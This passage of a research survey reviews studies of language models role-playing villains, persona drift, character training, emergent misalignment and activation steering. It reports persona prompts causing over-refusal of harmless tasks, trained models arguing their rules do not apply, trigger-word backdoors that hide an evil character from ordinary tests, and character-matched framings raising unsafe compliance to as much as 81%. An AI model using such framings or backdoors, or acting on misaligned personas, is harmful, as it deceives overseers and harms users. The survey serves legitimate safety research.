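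Their figures only partly support this. The 23 loyal villains had a higher average penalty (3.74) than deceitful villains, and even loyal paragons (3.43) did slightly worse than manipulative villains. Safety training would hardly discourage loyalty. Each character also has several traits, so the penalty for one trait includes failures due to the others.

In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. GLM-4.6 wrote a battle of wits in which she probes for weaknesses and he deflects. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, wrote a shouting match in which she insults him and he threatens and shoves her. The judge deducted 8 points from GLM's version and 16 from Claude's. Claude had replaced cunning with anger rather than refusing or making the characters nice, which suggests that it struggled more with deception than with hostility.

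General chat ability did not predict how well models played villains. Yi and colleagues compared their results with the Arena leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by general conversational quality. GLM-4.6 came first for villains and tenth in the Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first in the Arena but came fourteenth for villains. Across all 18 entries, the correlation between the two published scores is about 0.04. The comparison covers only leading models, so a very weak chatbot might still play villains worse.

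Yi and colleagues suggest that heavily safety-trained models, such as the Claude family, have the most trouble playing villains, but the evidence for this is weak. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.67 points lower as villains than as paragons, so Claude's lower villain score is partly due to its lower paragon score. Nobody measured how much safety training each model had received.

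### Refusal, softened acting or lack of skill

Moral RolePlay reports a single fidelity score and no count of refusals, so its results don't show whether a model with a low score refused the part, softened it, or couldn't write a good villain. A few refusals could lower the average as much as many slightly weak performances.

A better test compares one model before and after part of its post-training. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, using three successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. The first had learned from example dialogues. The second had also gone through preference training, which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable. The third had further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each version acted out scenes with three characters, and GPT-4o judged how faithfully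 it followed their profiles.

| Version of OLMo | Fidelity in moral scenes | Fidelity in immoral scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example dialogues | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 |

Preference training nearly halved fidelity in immoral scenes and slightly improved it in moral ones. A simple lack of skill cannot explain the drop, because the same model did better before the training. But this result comes from one model, and immoral scenes already scored 4.53 points lower before preference training, averaged across Jun and colleagues' three measures. They acknowledge that conflict and manipulation may be harder to write regardless of training.

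Jun and colleagues also tested whether the problem was that the characters were unfamiliar. They wrote detailed profiles for 109 characters from well-known films and series and 102 invented ones, and tried them on five models. Fame made little difference, but moral characters consistently scored higher, by 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point interview test and by 5.9 to 9.2 points in the longer scenes, where average scores ran from about 19 to 45. Human raters also preferred the moral characters, although only one person rated each performance.

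The gap depended on the content of the profile. Qwen3-235B's score in the scenes fell by 22.2 points when Jun and colleagues rewrote moral profiles as immoral ones, and rose by 3.5 when they did the reverse. The rewritten villains scored far below the original villains, so some of the fall probably came from the rewriting, perhaps because a wicked profile doesn't fit a known hero. Changing only the character's goals, which avoids much of this problem, still lowered the score by 12.1 points.

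As scenes included more immoral characters, the models still portrayed personality traits such as extraversion fairly well. Their portrayal of goals and morality declined the most. This fits the distinction between voice and values, and it is what we would expect if the models softened their portrayals.

Other evidence suggests that models can deceive when directly asked to. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) found that models became more deceptive when the prompt told them to be, and that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 were better at deceiving than the versions without that training. Following an instruction to mislead is easier than playing a subtle villain through a whole scene, so lack of skill could still explain some of the weakness. Together, though, the results suggest that softened acting is a large part of the explanation.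 How much outright refusal contributes is unknown, since Jun and colleagues did not report it either.

### Convincing villains and safe output

A model can write a convincing villain without producing dangerous text. When Jun and colleagues ran a safety classifier over the lines that two models wrote for immoral characters, it flagged only 0.2% to 0.3% of them. But those characters were talking to each other. If a user asks the villain for something harmful, portraying the character faithfully may require an unsafe reply.

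In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the term "risk coupling" for questions that fit a villain's background so well that answering in character means giving unsafe content, as when a player asks a bomb-making villain about his work. The risk is lower when the player asks a gentle character the same question or asks the villain about something unrelated.

They first compared nine models on a safety test and a role-playing test, and reported a trade-off in all of them. This part of the evidence is weak because of how they calculated it. With S as a model's normalised average safety score and U as its normalised role-playing score, they computed

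P_S = e^S / (e^S + e^U) and P_U = e^U / (e^S + e^U)

These two shares always add up to 1, so one must fall when the other rises, even if the model improves at both safety and role-playing. The shares therefore cannot be used to tell whether the two conflict.

Their controlled experiment is more informative, though it used fine-tuning instead of prompts. They picked out 21 villains from a set of 95 characters and trained Llama-3-8B on mixtures in which villain dialogue made up 0% to 50% of the examples. As the villain share grew, the model's knowledge of its roles and command of their style improved, while its safety scores for offensiveness and bias fell. The safety scores came from multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model recognises an insult or a prejudice but don't directly measure how often it produces one.

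Tang and colleagues then trained models to write target scores for role-playing and safety before each reply, based on how the question related to the character. They also added examples of high-risk pairings of villain and question. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the dialogues, the full method raised Llama-3-8B's role-playing score from 0.593 to 0.633 and its safety score from 0.550 to 0.649. In a Mistral model, safety rose from 0.645 to 0.722 but role-playing fell from 0.673 to 0.644. Without the extra high-risk examples, the Mistral model improved on both. Playing villains well therefore conflicts with replying safely in some training mixtures, but the size of the conflict varies. A model can learn to treat the combination of character and question as the source of risk without changing the villain's personality.

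### Refusal when nothing immoral is asked

Persona prompts can also make a model refuse harmless tasks. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a Muslim person" or "an able-bodied person". The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, or how polite or offensive a text is. The researchers varied the wording of each task in nine ways and tested a random sample of the combinations.

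With a persona in the prompt, the models refused the logic task 1.4% of the time on average, the politeness task 5.6% and the offensiveness task 14.7%. Refusal rates varied widely between models. On the offensiveness task, Llama-2-13B refused 87.4% of the time, Llama-3-8B 23.5% and Qwen2.5-32B never. Newer Llama and Qwen models generally refused less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

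Adding a persona raised refusal on the offensiveness task by 12.4 percentage points in Llama-2-13B, 14.1 in Llama-3-8B and 17.3 in Qwen1.5-32B. Llama-2-13B would have refused about three quarters of these requests without a persona, whereas Qwen1.5-32B refused only when the prompt mentioned one. Six models, including both Qwen2.5 models, refused almost no requests with or without a persona.

The refusal rate also depended on the persona's identity. Averaged over the politeness and offensiveness tasks, it was 14.7% for a Black persona and 12.3% for a White one, but 4.3% for a man and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. In a statistical comparison of all the factors, the choice of model had the most influence on refusal, followed by the task, the persona and then the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research may have overestimated the effect of personas by testing few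 models and tasks.

Wording ranked low on average, but some models were very sensitive to the form of the answer. Llama-3-8B refused 54.6% of offensiveness questions when it could explain its answer freely, more than twice its overall rate. Epifantsev and colleagues found a similar effect with multiple-choice questions, where an instruction to reply with one letter suppressed refusal.

None of these personas has bad values, so it is hard to explain the refusals as the default assistant objecting to a character's morals. Race and religion appear often in harmful requests, and a habit of refusing when certain words appear together would produce this pattern. The logic task is also more a request to predict how a person from the group would label the sentences than to become that person, so a model may instead be declining to generalise about a group. The count of refusals is rough because it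 relied on opening phrases, including "no", which can be an ordinary answer to a question about what someone would do.

### How a prompted persona fades

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tracked how personas fade over conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so any change in the answers came from the preceding conversation.

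The models' answers to personality questions moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished replies with a persona from replies without one fell by 41%. Even the longest conversations used no more than about three quarters of the models' context windows, so the characters did not fade simply because earlier text had dropped out of context. Larger models stayed in character better, but their characters also faded.

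Other studies found drift much earlier and in less dramatic personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes research in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that attention to the system prompt weakens as text accumulates. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), sarcastic personas generally became less hostile over 100 turns and cold ones became warmer, both moving towards an assistant's usual manner.

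The models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested at first refused fewer unsafe questions with a persona than without one, but the gap narrowed as the conversation went on. For instance, Gemma-3-27B answered a question about hurting someone when it first spoke as the vampire Lestat, but declined the same question after 102 rounds. The trait account of refusal predicts this pattern, because it treats refusal as part of the assistant character, and the models returned to that character as the persona faded.

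Models with a persona refused more safe questions from the start than the model without one, which refused few. Their refusal rate kept rising in conversations about the character's life. Gemma, speaking as the witch Mary Sibley, at first helped stage a massacre for a television show but refused after 102 rounds. The rate did not rise in the same way in conversations about practical tasks. A return to the default assistant cannot explain both results.

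Some of these refusals come from the character. When a user asked for Minnie Mouse's address, Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the sharp-tongued teenager Juno MacGuff, replied that she was nobody's personal assistant. A judge counts this as a refusal, but it has nothing to do with safety. The opposite error occurs when a model answers a harmful question with something harmless instead of refusing. Asked how to snipe a politician, a small Gemma model playing the hapless manager Michael Scott talked about exposing the politician's lack of connection with people. Refusal rates under a persona therefore reflect both the model's safety training and the character's temper and misunderstandings.

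*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models with no assigned character often drift away from the default assistant in long conversations about therapy or philosophy but stay close to it in conversations about coding. Practical tasks may therefore restore the assistant because they are the kind of work assistants do, and the length of the conversation may matter less.

### What prompting alone leaves open

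Suppose a model plays a swindler whose lies fool nobody. The model may have adopted the persona only partly and written most of his lines as its default assistant. Or it may have represented the swindler fully, but post-training made it unlikely to choose the words for his best lies. The text could be the same in both cases. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) draws a related distinction between an identity that the model still represents and one that it speaks as.

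When refusals return in long conversations, the cause is ambiguous for the same reason. The model may now be playing a different character, or it may attend less to an instruction that had been suppressing its refusals. Both would happen at once if the prompt's influence faded. Separating them requires measuring the activations, or using a character trained into the weights, which doesn't depend on a prompt.

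## Training a character into the weights compared with prompting it

If character training works, a model trained as a villain has no milder character to revert to. Comparing trained personas with prompted ones helps show which refusals and disclaimers come from the default assistant character and which remain after training replaces it.

### How character training works

AI companies train characters into their assistants but publish few details of how they do it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They used it to train each of 11 personas into three small chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B). Most of the personas are ways of speaking, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three are mainly about values: one puts human flourishing first, one loves all living beings, and a "misaligned" one hides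 malice in advice that looks helpful.

The method starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements that describe the character. For instance, the humorous persona's constitution includes a fondness for gentle teasing.

The next step is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answers the same prompts without it. Each pair of answers then becomes a training example for direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, with the teacher's answer as the preferred one. The standard DPO loss for one pair is

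L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the teacher's answer and y⁻ the student's, π is an answer's probability under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before training, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the teacher's answer by 10 and leaves the student's unchanged, the loss falls to 0.31. They also added a term that keeps the student close to its original behaviour and one that rewards the teacher's answer directly. The training examples never include the constitution, so the student learns to answer as if it were always present.

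In the last step the student produces its own training data. It writes 1,000 replies to each of ten prompts for texts such as letters to its former self, diary entries and encyclopedia-style biographies, and it holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. The nonchalant Llama, for example, expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

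To see whether the training had changed more than style, Maiya and colleagues had each model silently pick one of two traits to adopt, drawn from a list of about 150, and asked a judge to guess which it had picked. They used thousands of these choices to rank each model's preferred traits. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona. Traits opposed to a constitution also fell in the rankings, although the constitutions described only what the character should be like. This suggests that the models learned a whole character and not just the listed traits.

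In one example from Maiya and colleagues, the original Llama was asked where to buy steroids and declined in a single sentence. Five trained versions also withheld the information, but in different ways. The sarcastic one mocked the user's ambitions and pointed to legal supplements, and the nonchalant one suggested seeing a doctor. Some of these replies are redirections more than refusals. Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training changes manner more than content. Both the gate account and the trait account of refusal would predict this result. The trait account does so because none of the five characters had a reason to help someone buy steroids.

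### Telling a model to drop the act

The main test in *Open Character Training* measures whether a model keeps its persona when told to drop it. The models answered 500 ordinary prompts, then answered them again with one of eight instructions added, such as to stop role-playing, to be neutral or to respond as they normally would. A classifier trained on replies given without these instructions then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each reply. Its accuracy would be low if the models had gone back to sounding like a generic assistant.

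Personas set by a system prompt often gave way to the generic assistant. Steering was much more robust than prompting in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. The trained personas were the most robust on average, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

However, the added instruction leaves a prompted model with two conflicting instructions, and when it drops the persona it is following the later one. For a trained model, responding normally may mean responding in character. The test is therefore good evidence of each model's default behavior, but weaker evidence of how fully a prompted model adopts a persona when no later instruction contradicts the prompt. Robustness also has a drawback. One of the eight instructions asked for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and a model that stays sarcastic after that has failed to do what the user asked.

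In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the user asked to hear more, and a trained model wrote the next reply. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, rose from 0.79 after distillation alone to 0.95 after the full method for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. These figures don't include a prompted model, but they show that a single assistant-like reply can make a partly trained model revert towards the assistant, much as practical tasks weaken a prompted persona.

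Training can also change a model's answers when nothing in the conversation calls for a character. After Llama learned the misaligned persona, its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 45.9% to 34.1%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell, from 67.4% to 53.9%, so it may have lost knowledge as well as honesty. Qwen's results separate the two better, because its TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 35.6% while its MMLU score barely changed. But Qwen also lost about seven points on TruthfulQA when it learned the loving and flourishing personas, so malice does not explain the whole drop. The teacher's misaligned answers also contained many subtle errors, and the models may have learned to prefer false statements without learning to mislead deliberately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that persona fine-tuning changed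 what a model expressed much more than its internal representation of truth.

*Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a difference between prompting and fine-tuning Qwen2.5 to act paranoid. When prompted, the model mixed its suspicions with refusals, reminders that it was an AI and advice to seek professional help. After fine-tuning, it interpreted ambiguous events as threats without being told to and added no disclaimers. The refusals and breaks of character evidently came from the default assistant character, which was still active under the prompt. The results don't show whether fine-tuning replaced that character or only its habit of adding warnings. *Open Character Training* does not compare how often prompted and trained personas refuse.

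### Four versions of Voldemort

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Personascope* that a short prompt produces a deeper character than fine-tuning does, which is surprising if prompted personas are so brittle. Their test suite gives 30 items to a model that has taken on a persona, and GPT-4.1 judges the replies against a rubric. The results are used to calculate two scores, each from 0 to 1.

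Depth of adoption measures how firmly the model claims to be the character. It combines how often the model gives the character's name with whether it denies being an AI, admits to playing a role, stays in character when asked to drop it, and puts the character ahead of the assistant role. Value drift measures how far the persona moves the model towards harm. Five of its six parts concern refusals and answers to moral questions. The sixth is whether the character claims knowledge it could not have, such as Voldemort claiming to have mastered modern programming. A benign character such as Marie Curie scores near zero on value drift however deeply the model adopts her.

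Berczi and colleagues used four methods to make GPT-4.1 take on the character of Voldemort. All four versions gave his name when asked who they were, but they gave different answers when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists.

| Method | Depth of adoption | Value drift | Reply about journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 | Declined in the assistant's voice |
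| Fine-tuning, with the persona tied to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 | Suggested legal pressure |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 | Suggested blackmail |
| System prompt of two sentences | 0.99 | 0.64 | Suggested, in Voldemort's voice, discrediting them |

A model's name for itself is therefore a poor guide to its behavior. Individual replies are also a poor guide to overall value drift, since the tagged version gave harmful advice here but drifted just as much as the version that declined.

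The system prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity for both Voldemort and Stalin, but fine-tuning produced more drift on a few measures of values. The prompt's strength surprised Berczi and colleagues, so they tested whether the result would hold. Three other prompts that asked the model to play Voldemort gave depths of 0.91 to 0.96 and value drifts of 0.56 to 0.66. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar depth scores and a slightly lower value drift for the prompted version, 0.58 instead of 0.64.

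The exception was a prompt that gave only the character's name. Depth stayed high at 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18, compared with 0.41 for the fine-tuned version. Most of the harmful drift therefore came from the instruction to stay in character, and a model given only the name keeps most of the assistant's values.

Some personas changed the model's identity but barely changed its values. Thor is a self-description that models at the UK AI Security Institute adopted after training had made them broadly misaligned. When Berczi and colleagues evoked it again, the model called itself Thor in all eight trials but soon returned to the assistant's manner, and the persona's depth was 0.51. Spiral, a voice that GPT-4o can adopt after a short seed text, reached a depth of 0.81. Both refused all 40 harmful requests. On a set of questions about values where 100 is fully aligned, Thor scored 75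 and Spiral 96. Spiral refused in its own strange voice, so a model can keep refusing even when its manner has changed thoroughly.

No configuration in the study showed large value drift without also adopting the persona's identity, but this result is limited because nearly all the tests involved named characters. A model that becomes malicious while still calling itself an AI assistant would score low on depth and high on drift.

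The results also varied by model. Under a system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of only 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama-3.3-70B. Claude rarely refused the questions about its identity but mostly answered them as itself. It scored 0.43 on identifying as Voldemort, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.95. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training makes Claude resist other personas. They did not test this, but it fits the trait account, under which a strong default character would persist even when the model doesn't refuse.

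Several early findings weakened or disappeared when Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with neutral ones. The tagged version of one persona had seemed to describe the assistant as its subordinate, but the score for this fell from 0.80 to 0.00. The rate at which the Voldemort persona explained in character how it knew things Voldemort could not know fell from 0.94 to 0.55. The scores in the table use the neutral wording, but most of the other configurations rest on only eight samples per item, and the error estimates leave out variation between training runs.

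### Whether a short prompt can match fine-tuning

In a lecture for his course on post-training, Lambert, one of the researchers behind *Open Character Training*, ranks training above steering and steering above prompting. He says that prompting "gets shockingly far, but not stable". *Personascope* also found that prompting gets far, but its prompted Voldemort was also the most stable.

Model size may explain the difference. Maiya and colleagues used models with 4 to 8 billion weights, while Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion, and larger models may follow system prompts better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models stay in character longer.

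Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, provide a closer test, because they prompted and trained the same constitutions in two sizes of two model families, from 9 to 31 billion weights. The character was an agent that is cautious with money and other resources. They defined the right degree of caution with the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where x is in dollars. An agent with this function values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it should prefer a certain $40 to the coin flip, but should still take a good gamble over a certain $5. Dhoot and colleagues trained the models by having each one write answers while a frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its prompt, scored every token. The student then learned to minimise the average of

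log π(answer, student) − log π(answer, prompted copy)

over its own answers. The effect of the prompt is thus the target of the training, and matching the prompted copy counts as complete success.

The prompted models did about equally well in all four cases. The trained ones differed by family, not size. Both Gemma models came close to their prompted copies, while both Qwen models improved early and then levelled off well short of theirs. Within this range, size explains little about how well either method works, and post-training seems to matter more. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers respond less to persona prompts than models trained on examples, and that this training can make their role-play less expressive. The contrast between Claude and Llama also suggests that post-training matters more. Neither result rules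 out a difference between models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Nobody has compared those sizes with the method and measurements held fixed.

When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format of the decisions, for example by placing the choice within a longer piece of work, the best trained version of each Qwen model beat its own prompted copy, with average scores of 0.90 and 0.95. Training had looked worse than prompting for these same models on the standard questions. Picking the best of twelve constitutions somewhat inflates the trained models' results, but whether a single study favours training or prompting can evidently depend on the questions.

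The two main studies also measured different things. Maiya and colleagues looked for a recognisable style in answers to everyday prompts, while Berczi and colleagues looked at identity claims and harmful drift. A model could claim to be Voldemort and still explain a recipe in the style of an assistant.

Both studies asked models to abandon their personas, so adversarial pressure alone cannot explain why their results disagree. Models mostly dropped their prompted personas in *Open Character Training* but kept them in *Personascope*, probably because the main prompt in *Personascope* told the model to answer every later question in character. A request to step out of character therefore conflicted with an explicit instruction. The prompt in *Open Character Training* described the character's traits and goals and told the model not to comment on them, but did not tell it to stay in character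 for later requests.

The fine-tuning also differed. Maiya and colleagues trained on millions of tokens of the persona acting in character. In *Personascope*, the tagged version of Voldemort learned from harmless facts about him, which show who he is but not how he would answer a question about journalists. A prompt that asks for Voldemort's answers to everything had a large advantage over that kind of training. The studies therefore conflict less than they seem. In a model that accepts the role, a short prompt can produce as deep a performance as modest fine-tuning, while thorough character training changes what the model does when the prompt is empty or hostile.

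Prompts can also work against training when the trained character is a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They then used persona prompts to push both this model and an ordinary one towards bad medical advice. On five health evaluations, the ordinary model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the specially trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt for a careful medical persona raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the training had not made the model unresponsive to personas in general.

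This training also raised refusals, from 13.2% to 23.9% of replies on a set of alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues designed the conversations so that a blanket refusal would not be a good answer, so the increase is some evidence that refusal accompanies a more scrupulous character. The evidence is not strong, because the training also rewarded avoiding unnecessary risk, and refusing is one way to do that. The better scores did not depend on the extra refusals. Among pairs of replies in which neither model refused, the specially trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

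*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that later training that rewards the opposite conduct can overcome a trained character, though sometimes more slowly than in a model without character training. The paper also reports that the model may then generate arguments that its rules do not apply.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character unintentionally. Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in early 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and other narrow kinds of misconduct. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* (2025) treats it as one case of a wider pattern, in which a model learns an unfamiliar behaviour in a narrow setting and extends it far beyond that setting.

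Most replies from misaligned models are still acceptable. In the three used by *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to between 6% and 12.6%. The bad answers can be crude. Maiya and colleagues quote a misaligned GPT-4o that advised a user who was tired of her husband to have him killed. Their own misaligned Llama, trained on a full constitution, asked her leading questions about how suffocating the marriage felt. This is only one pair of replies, but it suggests that a small model can portray a subtle manipulator after training on examples of one.

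According to the persona selection model, emergent misalignment is an inference about character. If so, a model with a firmer good character should be able to learn a narrow bad habit without becoming bad in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues found roughly this when they trained models to give harmful medical advice. A model that had not gone through reinforcement learning lost 0.35 and 0.30 points on two health tests and 0.27 to 0.46 on three tests of general alignment. The model trained on beneficial traits lost nearly as much on the health tests (0.31 and 0.21) but only 0.07 to 0.16 on general alignment. However, any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same protective effect.

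Putting facts about a character in the prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. In the earlier study *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B harmless biographical facts about Hitler in its prompt. After about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. None of the facts showed it how to give a harmful answer, so it must have drawn on what it had learned about Hitler in training. GPT-4.1's Voldemort drifted far less when he was built from examples, so how readily a model makes this inference depends on the model or the character.

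Another explanation is that the fine-tuned model loses some of its ability to keep any character steady, rather than settling into a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how consistently models answered the same question under the same persona prompt. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind. Models trained on insecure code were still less consistent, and their answers more often changed in substance. GPT-4o's repeated answers differed by at least four points on the rating scale for 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question after training on insecure code, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before either. Any explanation based on a new, stable character also has to account for this instability.

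Standard tests can also miss emergent misalignment. Developers may try to prevent it by mixing good examples in with the bad ones, or by training on good examples afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained this way can look aligned on ordinary questions but still misbehave when a question resembles the bad training data. This happened even when insecure code was only 5% of the training mixture and the test questions merely asked for answers in a code-like format. The bad conduct was more extreme than anything in the training data, which fits the trait account, but a superficial cue controlled whether it appeared, which is closer to the habit account.

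### Character as a hidden variable

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain these observations together by distinguishing a model's character, the disposition it has learned, from the persona it displays. Character is a latent variable, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from behaviour. A model can have a bad character and still behave well until something in the prompt brings that character out.

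To test this, researchers had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or a hallucinating one that confidently makes things up. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on these answers and compared the evil versions with models trained on wrong answers written in no particular character. The evil versions gave far more malicious replies, including on topics outside their training, and kept their MMLU scores. The models trained on wrong answers showed almost no malice and lost some knowledge.

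Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes more from learning a character than from learning errors. Their experiment does separate misalignment from loss of ability. But GPT-5 had been told to be openly malicious, so the evil examples were much more extreme than the wrong answers, and it is not surprising that they taught more malice. The judge also counted answers as misaligned only if they showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Jagadeesh and colleagues used broader measures and found that training on bad medical advice alone can do considerable damage.

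Su and colleagues then looked at requests for harmful help. The evil model gave malicious answers to innocent questions, but it could still fail to answer a malicious request put to it directly. It often complied when the request was framed to suit the character's outlook. The table gives the unsafe-response rate under such framings before and after training. They counted a reply as unsafe only if someone could act on it.

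| Trained character | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

In a related experiment, researchers trained models to show a bad character only when a trigger word appeared. Without the trigger, these models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests, so someone who tested only direct requests would have judged them safe. With the trigger and a matching framing, they gave unsafe responses 44% to 95% of the time.

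An evil assistant that still turns down direct requests is hard to explain with a simple version of the trait account. If refusal were just part of being good, it should have disappeared along with the goodness. It may have remained because the training examples were answers to everyday questions, which gave the model no practice in complying with openly harmful requests. A habit or gate that responds to such requests could therefore have survived the training. On this reading, the framing works because it avoids the cues that trigger refusal, and the model then answers in its new character.

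The hallucinating models complied about as often as the evil ones, although they had learned to invent facts, not to wish anyone harm. Perhaps any strong character that displaces the assistant weakens refusal under a suitable framing. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples without a refusal may also weaken it, regardless of character. Su and colleagues used the original models as the control, but a model trained on good answers to the same questions would be a better one.

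Their evidence from inside the models has a similar limit. They computed a persona vector for evil, a direction in the activations associated with the trait, and measured how far replies lay along it. In the evil Qwen, replies to successful matched framings scored high, while replies to failed direct requests stayed near the baseline. But they averaged the activations over the whole reply, and a reply full of malicious advice should lie further along an evil direction than a refusal, whatever caused the model to write it. They describe this evidence as correlational. Testing whether the direction controls the character requires moving the activations along it and checking whether the behaviour changes.

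## Steering a model away from its default assistant character

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues ran this kind of test on the default assistant. They located the assistant among hundreds of other characters in the activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), then steered the models towards and away from it. If the trait account is right, steering away from the assistant should weaken refusal.

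### From 275 roles to one axis

The study began with a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. The questions included how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model separated replies that fully played the role from replies that showed some of the role's traits while still identifying as an AI, and rejected the rest.

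To compute each role vector, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the accepted replies. A role could have two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, if each was based on at least ten replies. Each of the three models had between 377 and 463 vectors.

To see how the characters differed, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Four of these directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for vectors with thousands of entries.

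The first component was almost the same in all three models. The roles' similarities to it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. The later components differed more between models.

The default assistant was 3% of the range from one end of the first component, but at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine. The main difference between characters in these models is therefore how much they resemble the assistant. This result partly depends on the list of roles, since a list without ghosts or sea monsters might have produced a different first component. But a second analysis with 240 traits gave a similar result, with conscientious, methodical and calm at one end and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other.

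The Assistant Axis itself is a difference of means:

a = d̄ − r̄

Here d̄ is the average activation of the default assistant on the same questions, and r̄ is the average of the vectors for all fully played roles. In the middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the first component does not always separate the assistant from other characters. For example, it did not clearly separate them in Llama 3.1 70B.

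In Qwen, the traits closest to the assistant end included transparent, grounded and flexible, and those furthest from it included enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. These words describe how a character comes across more than its moral values.

### Invented lives and mystical prose

The first steering experiment used 50 roles that are close to the assistant, such as lawyer, researcher and debugger. Unsteered models usually play these roles as an AI that offers legal or technical help. Lu and colleagues added a multiple of the axis to the activations at every token and asked the models who they were, where they came from and whether they were role-playing.

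Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to drop their AI identity. Before steering, Qwen in the role of an economist said a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the steered model claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. The prompts supplied only the occupation, so the model invented the names and histories.

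| Model | Identity after steering away from the assistant | Effect of stronger steering |
|---|---|---|
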